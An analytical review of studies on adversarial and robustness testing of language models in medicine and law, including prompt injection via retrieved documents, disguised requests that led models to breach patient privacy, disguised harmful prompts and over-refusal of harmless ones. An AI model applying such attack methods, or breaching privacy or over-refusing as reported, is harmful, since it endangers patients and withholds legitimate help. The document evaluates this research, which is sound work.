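The 94% is the median model's failure rate. A figure caption labels it a mean, but the separate averages of 86.7% for proprietary models and 98% for open ones imply a mean of at most about 92%. The rate covers only questions the model first answered correctly, including lucky guesses, which are easily overturned. A model that answers 86% of MedQA correctly, the median score, and then fails on 94% of those questions is right both times on about 5% of all the questions.

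Some of the loss may come from the new instruction in step 2. That instruction alone lowered the median score from 86% to 80%, and three models (Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3) lost more than 35%.

The 94% figure depends most on the number of tries. If each try had the same independent chance of working, a 43% chance would produce 94% after five tries (1 − 0.57⁵). For o4-mini, the corresponding chance is 21%. Real tries are neither independent nor equally strong, since the attacker learns from the replies and combines changes in later tries. But treating the 94% as the effect of one change to a question overestimates that effect considerably.

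A hospital can't treat the 94% as a failure rate in actual use, for the same reason it can't treat the results of any other search for weaknesses that way. Patients don't follow up an assistant's answer by asking which of nine treatments are not the best one. The result does undermine the argument that developers make from high MedQA scores. A high score doesn't show that a model can apply the same knowledge when the form of the question changes, and these 16 models usually couldn't.

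### DAS beyond exam questions

HealthBench is a set of open-ended health questions for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. The DAS team used 192 cases and the six models that did best on them. Here the attacker had only one try. It picked a criterion that the model's first answer had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the prompt to make the model miss it. Every model failed more than 70% of the time, and the average failure rate was 76%.

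This result is harder to attribute to the exam format, and the scorer seems good, since it agreed with physicians on 189 of 197 responses. However, the attacker chose its target after reading the first answer, and a long answer to any reworded question may leave out a point that an earlier answer included. Making harmless changes to the same prompts would show how much of the 76% comes from rewording alone.

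The privacy results are more worrying because the models failed without any attack. The team wrote 81 requests that a hurried staff member might make, such as to draft an email or social media post that would reveal a patient's details. On average, the models produced text that breached privacy rules in 86% of cases. An explicit instruction to comply with US and European privacy law lowered this to 67%. The researchers then disguised the requests, and the most effective disguise was a reminder to keep the patient's information confidential. After all the disguises, Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, 73%. All 81 requests were designed to elicit a breach, so the 86% figure doesn't apply to ordinary requests.

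For the bias test, the team used 415 clinical questions and recorded a failure whenever an added detail changed the model's usual answer. Adding a sentence that cited, for example, a senior colleague's opinion or a recent case changed the answer 81% of the time. Changes to the patient's identity, language or emotional tone each did so about 24% of the time. The test did not require the new answer to be worse. The questions also deliberately omit clinical detail, so several answers may be defensible and a colleague's opinion might reasonably decide between them. The 81% is therefore not the share of recommendations that became biased.

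The hallucination test used 131 fixed prompts that had already made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 produce false information. The reported hallucination rate is 74%, which is higher than the averages for both proprietary models (62.6%) and open models (72.5%) because it corrects for the scorer's mistakes. Combining the two groups gives 66.6%. The scorer caught 83.2% of real hallucinations, and its overall accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of about 19.4%. Reversing the earlier formula gives (66.6 − 19.4) ÷ (83.2 − 19.4), or 74%. The correction adds about seven percentage points, so a buyer comparing this rate with another study's would need to know whether both were corrected.

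### Typing errors and rewording

Tests of ordinary variation give much milder results. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to text, replaced words with similar-sounding ones ("disease" and "decease"), or deleted words. They tested three levels of each change on a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a small medical model. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of tweets, sort medical abstracts by disease and answer questions about patient notes.

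Performance was stable (a loss of less than 5%) or better in 151 of 270 results, or 56%. In 15 results, the model lost more than half of its original score. The researchers got 270 results from 72 settings by counting each setting three or four times under different measures of performance. Counting each setting once gives almost the same share, 40 out of 72. All four severe losses in that count came from deleting words.

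That pattern makes sense, since a typing error usually leaves the word recognisable, while a deletion removes information. If a patient leaves out the name of her drug, the best reply is to ask for it, and guessing the drug correctly doesn't make a model safer.

Some of the improvements are also suspect. In one example, the expected label for an abstract about gallbladder cancer was "digestive system disease". The model called it a neoplasm, meaning a tumour, and the scorer marked this wrong. When the researchers garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model chose the expected label because it could no longer read the most important word in the text.

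Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, warns that models "often break down" when a sentence is reordered, but the reported declines are smaller than this suggests. On 100 questions from MedMCQA, another medical exam set, five older models gave valid responses 98% to 99% of the time with the original wording, about 96% after medical synonyms replaced some of the terms, and 93% to 95% after changes to sentence structure. Instruction-following fell slightly more for some models.

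Flaws in the test may account for some of these small losses. One of the paper's synonym examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument for doing it). The paper also doesn't make clear whether a "valid" response has to be medically correct. Its models include GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, which are several generations old.

Neither study supports the idea that a typo routinely changes medical advice, though they don't rule out that it sometimes does. If a loss of four or five percentage points carried over to patient messages, it would add 40,000 to 50,000 bad drafts a year at the hospital in the earlier example, but results from sorting tweets can't establish whether it would.

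### Missing and altered evidence

The hospital assistant may receive a question about a scan without the scan. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models for this kind of failure, using picture-based case questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all now superseded.

Removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 81% to 68% on the NEJM questions, but only from 87% to 83% on the JAMA questions. A model can evidently answer many of the JAMA questions from the text alone, so it could score highly on a test of reading medical images without reading many of them.

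The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the picture. Guessing among the five options would score 20%. Without the picture, GPT-5 scored 38% and three other models scored between 34% and 38%. GPT-4o scored 3%, mostly because it declined to answer. A leaderboard would rank GPT-4o last, even though declining was the right response to questions that could not be answered without the picture.

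Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions to find out how the other models were guessing. Without the picture, GPT-5's score fell to 20%, the level of chance. The text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so its earlier advantage over chance must have come from the original options, perhaps because it had seen the questions in training or because some diagnoses are more often correct. With the picture, the same replacement raised its score from 66% to 91%, because the wrong options were now easy to rule out.

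The paper's evidence that models rely on answer positions is weaker. Without pictures, reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score from 38% to 32%, a difference of ten questions out of 175, which the paper attributes to this reliance. With pictures, reordering raised the score by eight questions, which the paper says may be chance. One of the five models in this test had the same score after reordering when it was tested without pictures.

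The most direct test of sensitivity used 40 questions in which the researchers swapped the picture for one that matched a different option. GPT-5 scored 83% with the original pictures and 52% with the new ones. The model may have memorized the original answers, or the new pictures may have been harder to interpret, as the paper acknowledges. For a hospital, the tests without pictures are more useful, because records go missing and staff can easily check whether an assistant detects this.

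### False details and safety reminders

A patient's message can also contain something that doesn't exist. Omar and colleagues (2025) put one invented test, sign or disease into each of 300 clinical descriptions written by doctors, and asked six models about them. The models accepted or elaborated on the invention in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Such an invention is similar to the false premise about the US prime minister, but harder to spot, because medicine has many real tests that few people have heard of.

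The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which emotional manipulation and adversarial prompts raised the rate at which models gave dangerous medical misinformation without a warning from 6.2% to as much as 37.5%. It also describes a study of 25 ordinary patient questions about haemorrhoids in which no model gave directly harmful advice. The two results are compatible, since a model can handle routine questions well and still produce misinformation when prompts are manipulative.

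A developer might hope to solve these problems by adding a reminder to the model's instructions. Three studies measured the effect.

| Failure | Without a reminder | With a reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaching patient privacy | 86% | 67% | 23% |
| Accepting an invented clinical detail | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| Making a potentially harmful choice | 16.6% | 10.1% | 39% |

The privacy figures are from DAS, and the figures on invented details are from Omar and colleagues. The last row is from a study of 20 models published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026.

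MedGuard is a test with 1,000 expert-checked questions, and its measures include fairness, privacy and resistance to manipulation. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that instructions emphasising safe behaviour brought only limited and inconsistent improvements across the test's measures.

Reminders can also make answers less useful. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, instructions to reduce harm had this effect because the models became more reserved and gave patients less to act on. The assistant that tells everyone to contact their care team has the same problem. A reminder is easy enough to add that it is worth trying, but a hospital should test it on ordinary questions too, and shouldn't count on it to remove most failures, since more than half remained in all three rows of the table.

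### Harmful requests and hidden instructions

CARES, a 2025 medical test set of over 18,000 prompts, presents harmful requests in both plain and disguised forms. Many of the models tested complied with harmful requests that had been subtly reworded, and also refused harmless requests with unusual wording. Making a model refuse more often would reduce its compliance with harmful requests but increase its refusals of harmless ones.

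Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, studied prompt injection in medicine. Only 1,226 of the 9,697 items in their set are attacks, and the rest are ordinary or borderline questions for comparison. The 13 models are all open, from families such as Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and MedGemma.

Most injection tests measure only whether the attack worked. Lee and colleagues graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4 and reported two rates, for answers graded 2 or higher and for answers graded 3 or higher. Instructions hidden in retrieved documents produced a larger share of moderate harm than instructions in the user's message. Defences that lowered the first rate did not always lower the second. A hospital that chose a defence by attack success rate alone could therefore prevent many minor errors without preventing the dangerous ones.

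The rates need careful interpretation because another language model did the grading, and only 72.8% of its verdicts on the attacks were readable. The researchers counted the rest as unsafe, which is cautious but can account for most of the reported rate. If 20% of the readable verdicts were "harmful", the reported rate would be about 42% (0.728 × 20% + 27.2%). The researchers also report rates without the unreadable verdicts, which are the better guide to how often the models did harm.

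The choice of grader also affected the ranking of models. For serious harm from hidden instructions, one alternative grader's ranking was close to the main grader's (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but another's was only loosely similar (0.46). Every hidden-instruction test began with the malicious document already in the model's input, so the results measure only the chance of harm after a model receives such a document.

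### How many tests resemble routine care

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies available by September 2025. They asked whether a clinician could plausibly put each test's question to a model during routine work. The answer was yes for 11 studies, mixed for 3, and no for 19.

Fifteen of the 19 relied on deception, such as hiding instructions in an image or asking a model to explain why a wrong answer was right. Three used inputs that no clinical process would produce, such as text with key words masked out. The last swapped a patient's basic attributes. By these rules, the half-deleted text in the study by Joshi and colleagues would probably not count as plausible either.

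Nineteen of the 33 studies involved experts whose field matched the test, though the review lists the experts' field as unknown for four of the 19. Five more studies used people from another field or with less training, including a medical student, and nine involved no experts. Matched experts didn't guarantee a realistic test, since only 8 of the 19 studies that had them were plausible.

The review classifies MedFuzz, CARES, the test with invented details and the 2025 preprint of DAS as implausible. It also records no expert involvement for DAS, although the published version describes several checks by physicians. Those checks establish that the changed questions have correct answers, but they don't show whether anyone would ask them.

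The classification suits tools for clinicians better than the hospital assistant. A doctor is unlikely to ask about a disease that doesn't exist, but a patient may have read about one online. Chang and colleagues allow for honest mistakes by patients, so the same invented detail could be plausible or implausible depending on how the tester frames it. They conclude that the existing evidence is not enough to support decisions about deploying models for clinical decision support. That seems right for the second premise, the link between test prompts and prompts in use, since the researchers in most of these studies never tried to establish one.

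### Where the findings agree and disagree

Models repeatedly gave way to misleading content in the DAS tests, the test with invented details and the study of emotional manipulation, although these used different prompts and scorers. The size of the effect varies with the material. Pan and colleagues found that biased framing changed 81% of answers to questions about ambiguous cases, but their paper is inconsistent about exam questions, calling the framing highly effective in one place and ineffective in another. They suggest that models have learned to ignore such cues in familiar exam questions. If so, exam-based tests may understate how easily a confident claim from a patient's neighbour could sway the assistant.

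The other common weakness is answering without enough information. Models guessed at diagnoses when the image was missing, and in the noise study they did worst when words were missing. Typing errors and paraphrases hurt their performance much less. A hospital with a limited budget would do better to test models on incomplete records and prompts that contain mistaken beliefs than to add more misspelled prompts.

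Findings about patients' identity are harder to reconcile. In MedGuard, the average score for treating racial groups equally was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. In DAS, changing the patient's identity altered only about 24% of answers. Models predict mortality risk or healthcare costs in MedGuard's equity questions, while in DAS they choose from a few options, so a small shift in a model's judgement may change its MedGuard prediction but not its DAS answer. MedGuard's scoring also counts any change in the prediction as unfair, which is doubtful for sex because sex can be medically relevant to mortality.

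Model rankings also change from test to test. In DAS, o4-mini was best at resisting changes to exam questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 did best on privacy. DeepSeek-R1 was among the harder models to defeat on exam questions, but it breached privacy in every scenario once the prompts were disguised. The top scorer on HealthBench, o3, was no more resistant to attack than the other five models, whose differences were small enough to be due to chance.

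MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma-3, produced fewer hallucinations than the original in every category, but both models breached privacy in more than 90% of cases even after an explicit instruction to obey the law. Models that reason at length did comparatively well when Bedi and colleagues removed the familiar answer, but in DAS they hallucinated slightly more often than the others (68.7% versus 64.7%). A hospital choosing between two models would need to decide which failures matter most for its own use before looking at any ranking.

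## Whether medical test scores predict results with patients and clinicians

The fifth premise is that a model with fewer errors on a test will also do less harm once patients and clinicians are involved.

### What a correlation of 0.59 allows

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 evaluations of 85 language models from 168 published studies. For each clinical task, they compared the models' ranking on that task with their ranking on standard benchmarks. MedQA, the licensing-exam set that DAS starts from, predicted the clinical results best, with a rank correlation of 0.59.

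A second measure, Kendall's tau, is easier to interpret. It is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. For MedQA it was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs. The last column of the table gives this percentage for each kind of task.

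| Kind of task | Tasks compared | Rank correlation with MedQA | How often the higher scorer did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Extracting information from text | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

The hospital assistant has to answer patients and find information in their records. For finding information, choosing a model by its MedQA score is only a little better than tossing a coin. These figures are rough because some rows are based on very few tasks and the studies compared an average of only 3.6 models per task. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores because they were unpublished.

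Most of the "clinical" results came from written case descriptions (about 39%), quizzes (23%) and board exams (16%) rather than from clinics, and two-thirds of all the evaluations were multiple choice. The 0.59 correlation is therefore partly between one exam and another. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with results on board exams but 0.54 with results on case descriptions. The data mostly support a claim about written questions, which is narrower than Kim and Yoon's conclusion that GPT-4 and GPT-4o often matched or exceeded doctors in real-world clinical settings.

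A hospital can use the correlation to help rank models, but not to estimate how often any of them will fail. If every model failed twice as often with patients as on the test, the rankings and the 0.59 correlation would stay the same. The correlation probably also overstates how well test scores would help a hospital choose between two leading models. The 85 models range from small open ones to GPT-4, and models that differ that much are easier to rank than two that both score above 95%.

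All the benchmarks in the analysis measure accuracy, and none is an adversarial set, so the 0.59 doesn't apply to a result like the maker's 970 acceptable drafts out of 1,000. To get a comparable figure for adversarial scores, researchers would have to compare several models' adversarial failure rates with the same models' results in patient care. None of the clinic studies discussed below did this, because each studied a single system.

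Models also perform worse on real records than on exams. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hager and colleagues in which models diagnosed real hospital patients from their records. Performance was up to 15% lower than on licensing exams, even though no patient or clinician took part.

### The same models with and without people

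In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues published a randomised study in *Nature Medicine* of what happens when members of the public consult a model. According to Adlam's *LLM chatbots look smart in tests*, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through ten medical scenarios designed by physicians, deciding what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as self-care at home or going to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now superseded, and the others used their usual sources.

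Given a complete description of the case, the models alone identified the condition 95% of the time. People using the models did so 34% of the time, no better than people without them. The models alone chose the right course of action 56% of the time, and people using them did so 44% of the time. Even alone, then, a model that nearly always recognises a condition may give poor advice about it.

Raman and colleagues reanalysed the study to find out where the 61 percentage points went. They changed one condition at a time:

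| What the score measures | Condition identified | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a complete description written by a doctor | 95% | |
| Model's answer to a single message written by a user | 83% | 12 |
| Model's answer in a conversation with a user | 64% | 19 |
| User's own answer after the conversation | 34% | 30 |

If the users who were right all got the answer from the model, then users gave the correct answer in only about half of the cases where the model had provided it (34 ÷ 64). The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information.

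Existing benchmarks and simulated conversations did not predict these problems. Developers often use a second language model to play the patient because it is cheap and can run without breaks. But a simulated patient that mentions every symptom and follows every instruction would hide the missing information in the second and third rows and the lost answers in the fourth.

Raman and colleagues call the first two losses in the table failures of "task assumptions", which testers can check by collecting real conversations. They attribute the last loss to "outcome assumptions" about what people do with an answer, which no set of prompts can check. They propose that every benchmark come with a card listing its assumptions. The card for this benchmark would list that doctors wrote the questions, that each question contained all the necessary information, and that the model's answer counted as the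 final decision. A hospital could then see that none of these assumptions holds for its assistant.

The even split between the two kinds of loss is less reliable than the distinction itself. The split comes from one study, and the "outcome" half is what remained after subtracting the rest. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may not generalise and that changing the conditions in a different order could give different individual losses. Measuring the second half doesn't require a trial with patients. Bean and colleagues measured it with volunteers and invented cases, and a hospital could do the same before exposing any patient to the assistant.

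The 34% can't be taken as the success rate of sick people using a model, because the volunteers had only a written scenario to work from. Somebody with a real headache knows how it feels and can answer further questions about it, but may also be frightened or in pain. The figure also doesn't apply directly to the hospital assistant, because its drafts go through a clinician before reaching the patient.

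*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists 28 cases from several fields in which systems scored well but had disappointing results in use. One is Epic's sepsis warning system, which is not a language model. It did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for cases where scores and results disagreed, so their list can't show how common such disagreements are.

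### A conversational system with real patients

The most favourable evidence on a system that talks to patients comes from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Patients described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked questions, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript and a summary.

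One hundred patients completed a chat with AMIE, and 98 of them attended their appointment. A doctor watched each chat live and could stop it for any of four reasons, including potential for clinical harm, but no doctor had to. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases, and its first choice was right, or very close, in 55.

None of the 98 chats had a safety stop, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such stops is about 3%. A rate of 3% would mean 30,000 stops in the hospital's million messages a year. Brodeur and colleagues switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Flash version after 50 chats, so the upper bound for either version alone is about 6%.

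Safety stops are also much rarer than errors. Three times, the supervising doctor spoke up without stopping the chat. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. If all three count as problems, the upper bound rises to nearly 8%. Supervisors also talked to every patient afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed. The study therefore supports the safety of AMIE with a doctor watching, but the hospital does not intend to use its assistant that way.

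Patients could take part only if they had a single complaint, used English as their main language and had a device other than a phone. The researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, but two patients whose records gave another reason for the visit started a chat and turned out to want to discuss these topics. The researchers could remove them from the study, but a hospital that opened its assistant to everyone would have to answer such patients.

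AMIE's 90% is far above the 34% in the study by Bean and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the problem has been solved, because it measures how often the right diagnosis appeared on AMIE's list, not whether patients picked it out or acted on it. The closest comparison is with the 64% for models in conversation with users, though even that is imperfect because AMIE could name up to seven conditions. AMIE may well have done better because it was built to ask for missing information, but to show this, researchers would have to give both kinds of system the same patients or scenarios.

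The final diagnosis is also an imperfect standard. No diagnostic test confirmed it in 52 of the 98 cases, and the doctors who made the diagnoses had been sent AMIE's suggestions. Independent physicians rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses and care plans about equally overall, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

### Tools that advise clinicians

Three large studies have tested models as advisers to health workers during real visits. Two tested AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for less time than doctors. AI Consult reads the notes as the officer types them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but can ignore its advice.

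*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers working with or without a decision support tool that ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI funded the study, and some OpenAI staff took part in it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, reports a later randomised trial of the tool, run in 2025. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days.

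The third study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), took place at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading a model's comments. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection.

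In all three studies, the tool looked better to people who judged the written record than it did by other measures.

| Study | Judged from written notes | Judged from patients or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% of patients not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without; not a significant difference |
| Agweyu and colleagues | More appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, fuller notes | Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool, 2.0% without; not a significant difference |
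| Abaluck and colleagues | Academic doctors preferred the revised plans | Doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement; laboratory results were mixed |

Abaluck and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has only the notes can check whether they are consistent, but can't see what the health worker overlooked or left out. A model that reads the same notes lacks the same information. It can turn an incomplete account of a patient into a tidy plan, which a reviewer may reasonably prefer. Giving the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded improved its advice, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

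The figures reported by Korom and colleagues imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of the Kenyan visits without the tool and 49% of those with it. Some of the errors avoided must matter to patients, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Two reviewers who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only a little more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement).

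The trial by Agweyu and colleagues doesn't show that the tool is useless either. Its two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Most patients in primary care recover whatever their clinician does, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect. If the tool cut treatment failures by 13%, from 2.0% to 1.74%, a trial would need roughly 43,000 patients in each group, compared with about 4,700 in this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

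For the hospital, the trial is better evidence of safety than of benefit. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. But a tool that comments on a clinician's plan has less opportunity to do harm than an assistant that writes the first draft.

The benefit in the first Penda study also depended on how managers introduced the tool. In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts, and treatment errors fell by a statistically insignificant 4%. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the officers and told them how they compared with their colleagues. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among those without it. The model hadn't changed, so no test of the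 model alone could have predicted the improvement.

### How much a clinician's check removes

The hospital is counting on clinicians to correct bad drafts. In Nigeria, the model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions moved a plan away from the doctor's choices about as often as towards them. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Although the researchers had warned them that the advice might be wrong, they were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Nearly all of them still said they found the advice helpful.

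These health workers have much less training than the clinicians who would check the hospital's drafts, and they would normally have referred 77% of these cases to a doctor. A doctor would probably choose better. Still, the health workers' satisfaction with the tool was no sign that they could tell its good advice from its bad, and a hospital shouldn't treat its own clinicians' satisfaction as evidence that they can.

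Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. The experts rated 918 as safe and appropriate or mostly so, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They also judged the clinician's decision to follow or ignore the alert unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts were rated neutral or worse, so at least 634 of those cases must have involved advice the experts considered good. Clinicians followed only 195 alerts in full, so their most common mistake was to ignore good advice or follow only part of it.

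An assistant that drafts replies creates the opposite risk. If a busy clinician does nothing, AI Consult's advice has no effect, but the assistant's draft goes out as written. The AMIE study gives some idea of how often clinicians are too busy. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned after seeing a patient, they reported that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. Those doctors weren't responsible for approving a draft, so the hospital's clinicians may be more diligent.

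None of these studies planted errors to measure what share of them clinicians catch, so the following figures are invented. Suppose 2% of the assistant's drafts contain a serious error and the reviewing clinician catches 90% of those errors. Then 0.2% of replies would go out with a serious error, which is 2,000 a year if the assistant drafts a million.

Now suppose that half of the errors are obvious, such as a tablet dose in litres, and the other half are plausible, such as the correct advice for a different scan. The clinician catches 95% of the obvious errors but only 50% of the plausible ones:

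(1% × 5%) + (1% × 50%) = 0.05% + 0.5% = 0.55%

That is 5,500 replies a year, nearly three times as many as before, and about nine in ten of them contain a plausible error. If the clinician also approves one draft in ten without reading it, the rate rises to about 0.7% (0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.55%).

The same example shows how a better test score can do little to help patients. Suppose a new version of the model makes half as many obvious errors and just as many plausible ones. Its error rate on the test falls by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%, but the rate after review falls only from 0.55% to 0.525%, because the clinician was already catching nearly all the obvious errors. If the new version instead made half as many plausible errors and just as many obvious ones, its error rate on the test would also be 1.5%, but its rate after review would be 0.3%.

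An adversarial test would therefore be more informative to the hospital if the scorer recorded how easy each error was to spot. The hospital could also measure its clinicians' catch rate by adding drafts with known errors to a practice queue that sends nothing to patients. If clinicians caught 50 of 100 plausible errors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 40% to 60%, which would rule out the 90% used in the first calculation. But clinicians who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, so their catch rate in routine work could be lower.

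### Harm that nobody records

Questions that no tester would call adversarial can still lead to harm. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* a 60-year-old man who wanted to replace the chloride in his diet after giving up table salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he used sodium bromide for three months, which is toxic when taken this way. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and needed hospital treatment. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide is a reasonable answer in some chemical contexts, so a scorer who saw only the question and the answer might have passed it.

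The doctors learned about the bromide because the man eventually told them what he had been taking. In many cases, clinicians would never find out. Suppose an assistant's advice harms 100 patients, 50 of them see a clinician about it, 10 of those mention the assistant, and clinicians report 5 of those cases to the hospital. A manager who sees five reports among a million messages might conclude that the assistant is extremely safe.

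The two Penda studies looked for harm in different ways, which affects how strong their evidence is. Korom and colleagues found no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm, but they relied on voluntary staff reports, and the routine eight-day follow-up call yielded no data for more than 60% of patients. Agweyu and colleagues set out to follow every patient for two weeks and lost contact with only 90 of about 9,700. They reported no sign of harm, which gives a hospital much more reason to believe that serious harm within those two weeks was rare. Both methods could still miss a patient who quietly follows bad advice for three months, as the man in Seattle did.

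## Adversarial tests and actual failures in legal work

Legal answers are hard to mark because they depend on where the user lives. *AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) gives "A valid contract requires offer, acceptance, and consideration" as an example of a basic legal fact. The statement is true in England and the United States, but French and German contracts don't need consideration (something of value given in return for a promise).

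Answers also depend on the date, since a new statute or ruling can make last year's correct answer wrong. Competent judges disagree about the answers to some questions. An opposing party may have a motive to mislead the legal research tool. Mistakes can take months to surface. For example, a badly drafted lease clause may cause no trouble until the landlord and tenant have a dispute.

### Different answers to the same hard question

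*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models give the same answer each time they are asked the same question. The questions came from 500 US federal appeals decisions in which two judges favoured one side and a third dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the original decisions were almost certainly in the tested models' training data. The tested models then had to say which party should win.

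Each of three models answered every question 20 times at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable one. The answers still varied, perhaps because of small rounding differences between the computers that ran the models.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
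| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest. If 95% of a model's answers to a question favour the tenant and 5% favour the landlord, the question has a 64% chance of counting as unstable (1 − 0.95²⁰), but two people who each ask once will get opposite answers only 9.5% of the time. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini had splits close to this one, so the table overstates how often two users would get contradictory advice.

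A tenant who asks a model the same question again and gets the same answer learns little about whether it is correct. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on 89% of the questions, but only 53% of its answers agreed with the court.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini slightly worse, with margins of error of about one percentage point. But those margins count the 20 answers to each question as independent tests. Allowing for the repetition widens them to about four points, and none of the three models then clearly differs from chance. Because the questions had divided the judges, this result is not strong evidence against the models.

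A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair just gave different weight to the same arguments. On such a question, the legal tool would help a tenant more by explaining why a court might rule either way, but a test that allows only two answers can't give credit for this. The test also provides little evidence about routine questions, because it contains only cases that split a court. Newer models have superseded all three models in the table.

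### Questions from people without lawyers

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks measure a model's best-case performance, because an expert has already selected and ordered the relevant facts. Tenants don't present their own cases this way. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, generally rated the lay people's claims lower.

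Lou and Shin altered 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exams, to show what a more realistic test might look like. They gave the questions to three small OpenAI models, all now superseded. In one version, they put a typo in every second, third or fourth word. In others, they added sentences about beautiful scenery, in blocks of 10 or 30 before and after the question, or two at a time between its sentences. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed.

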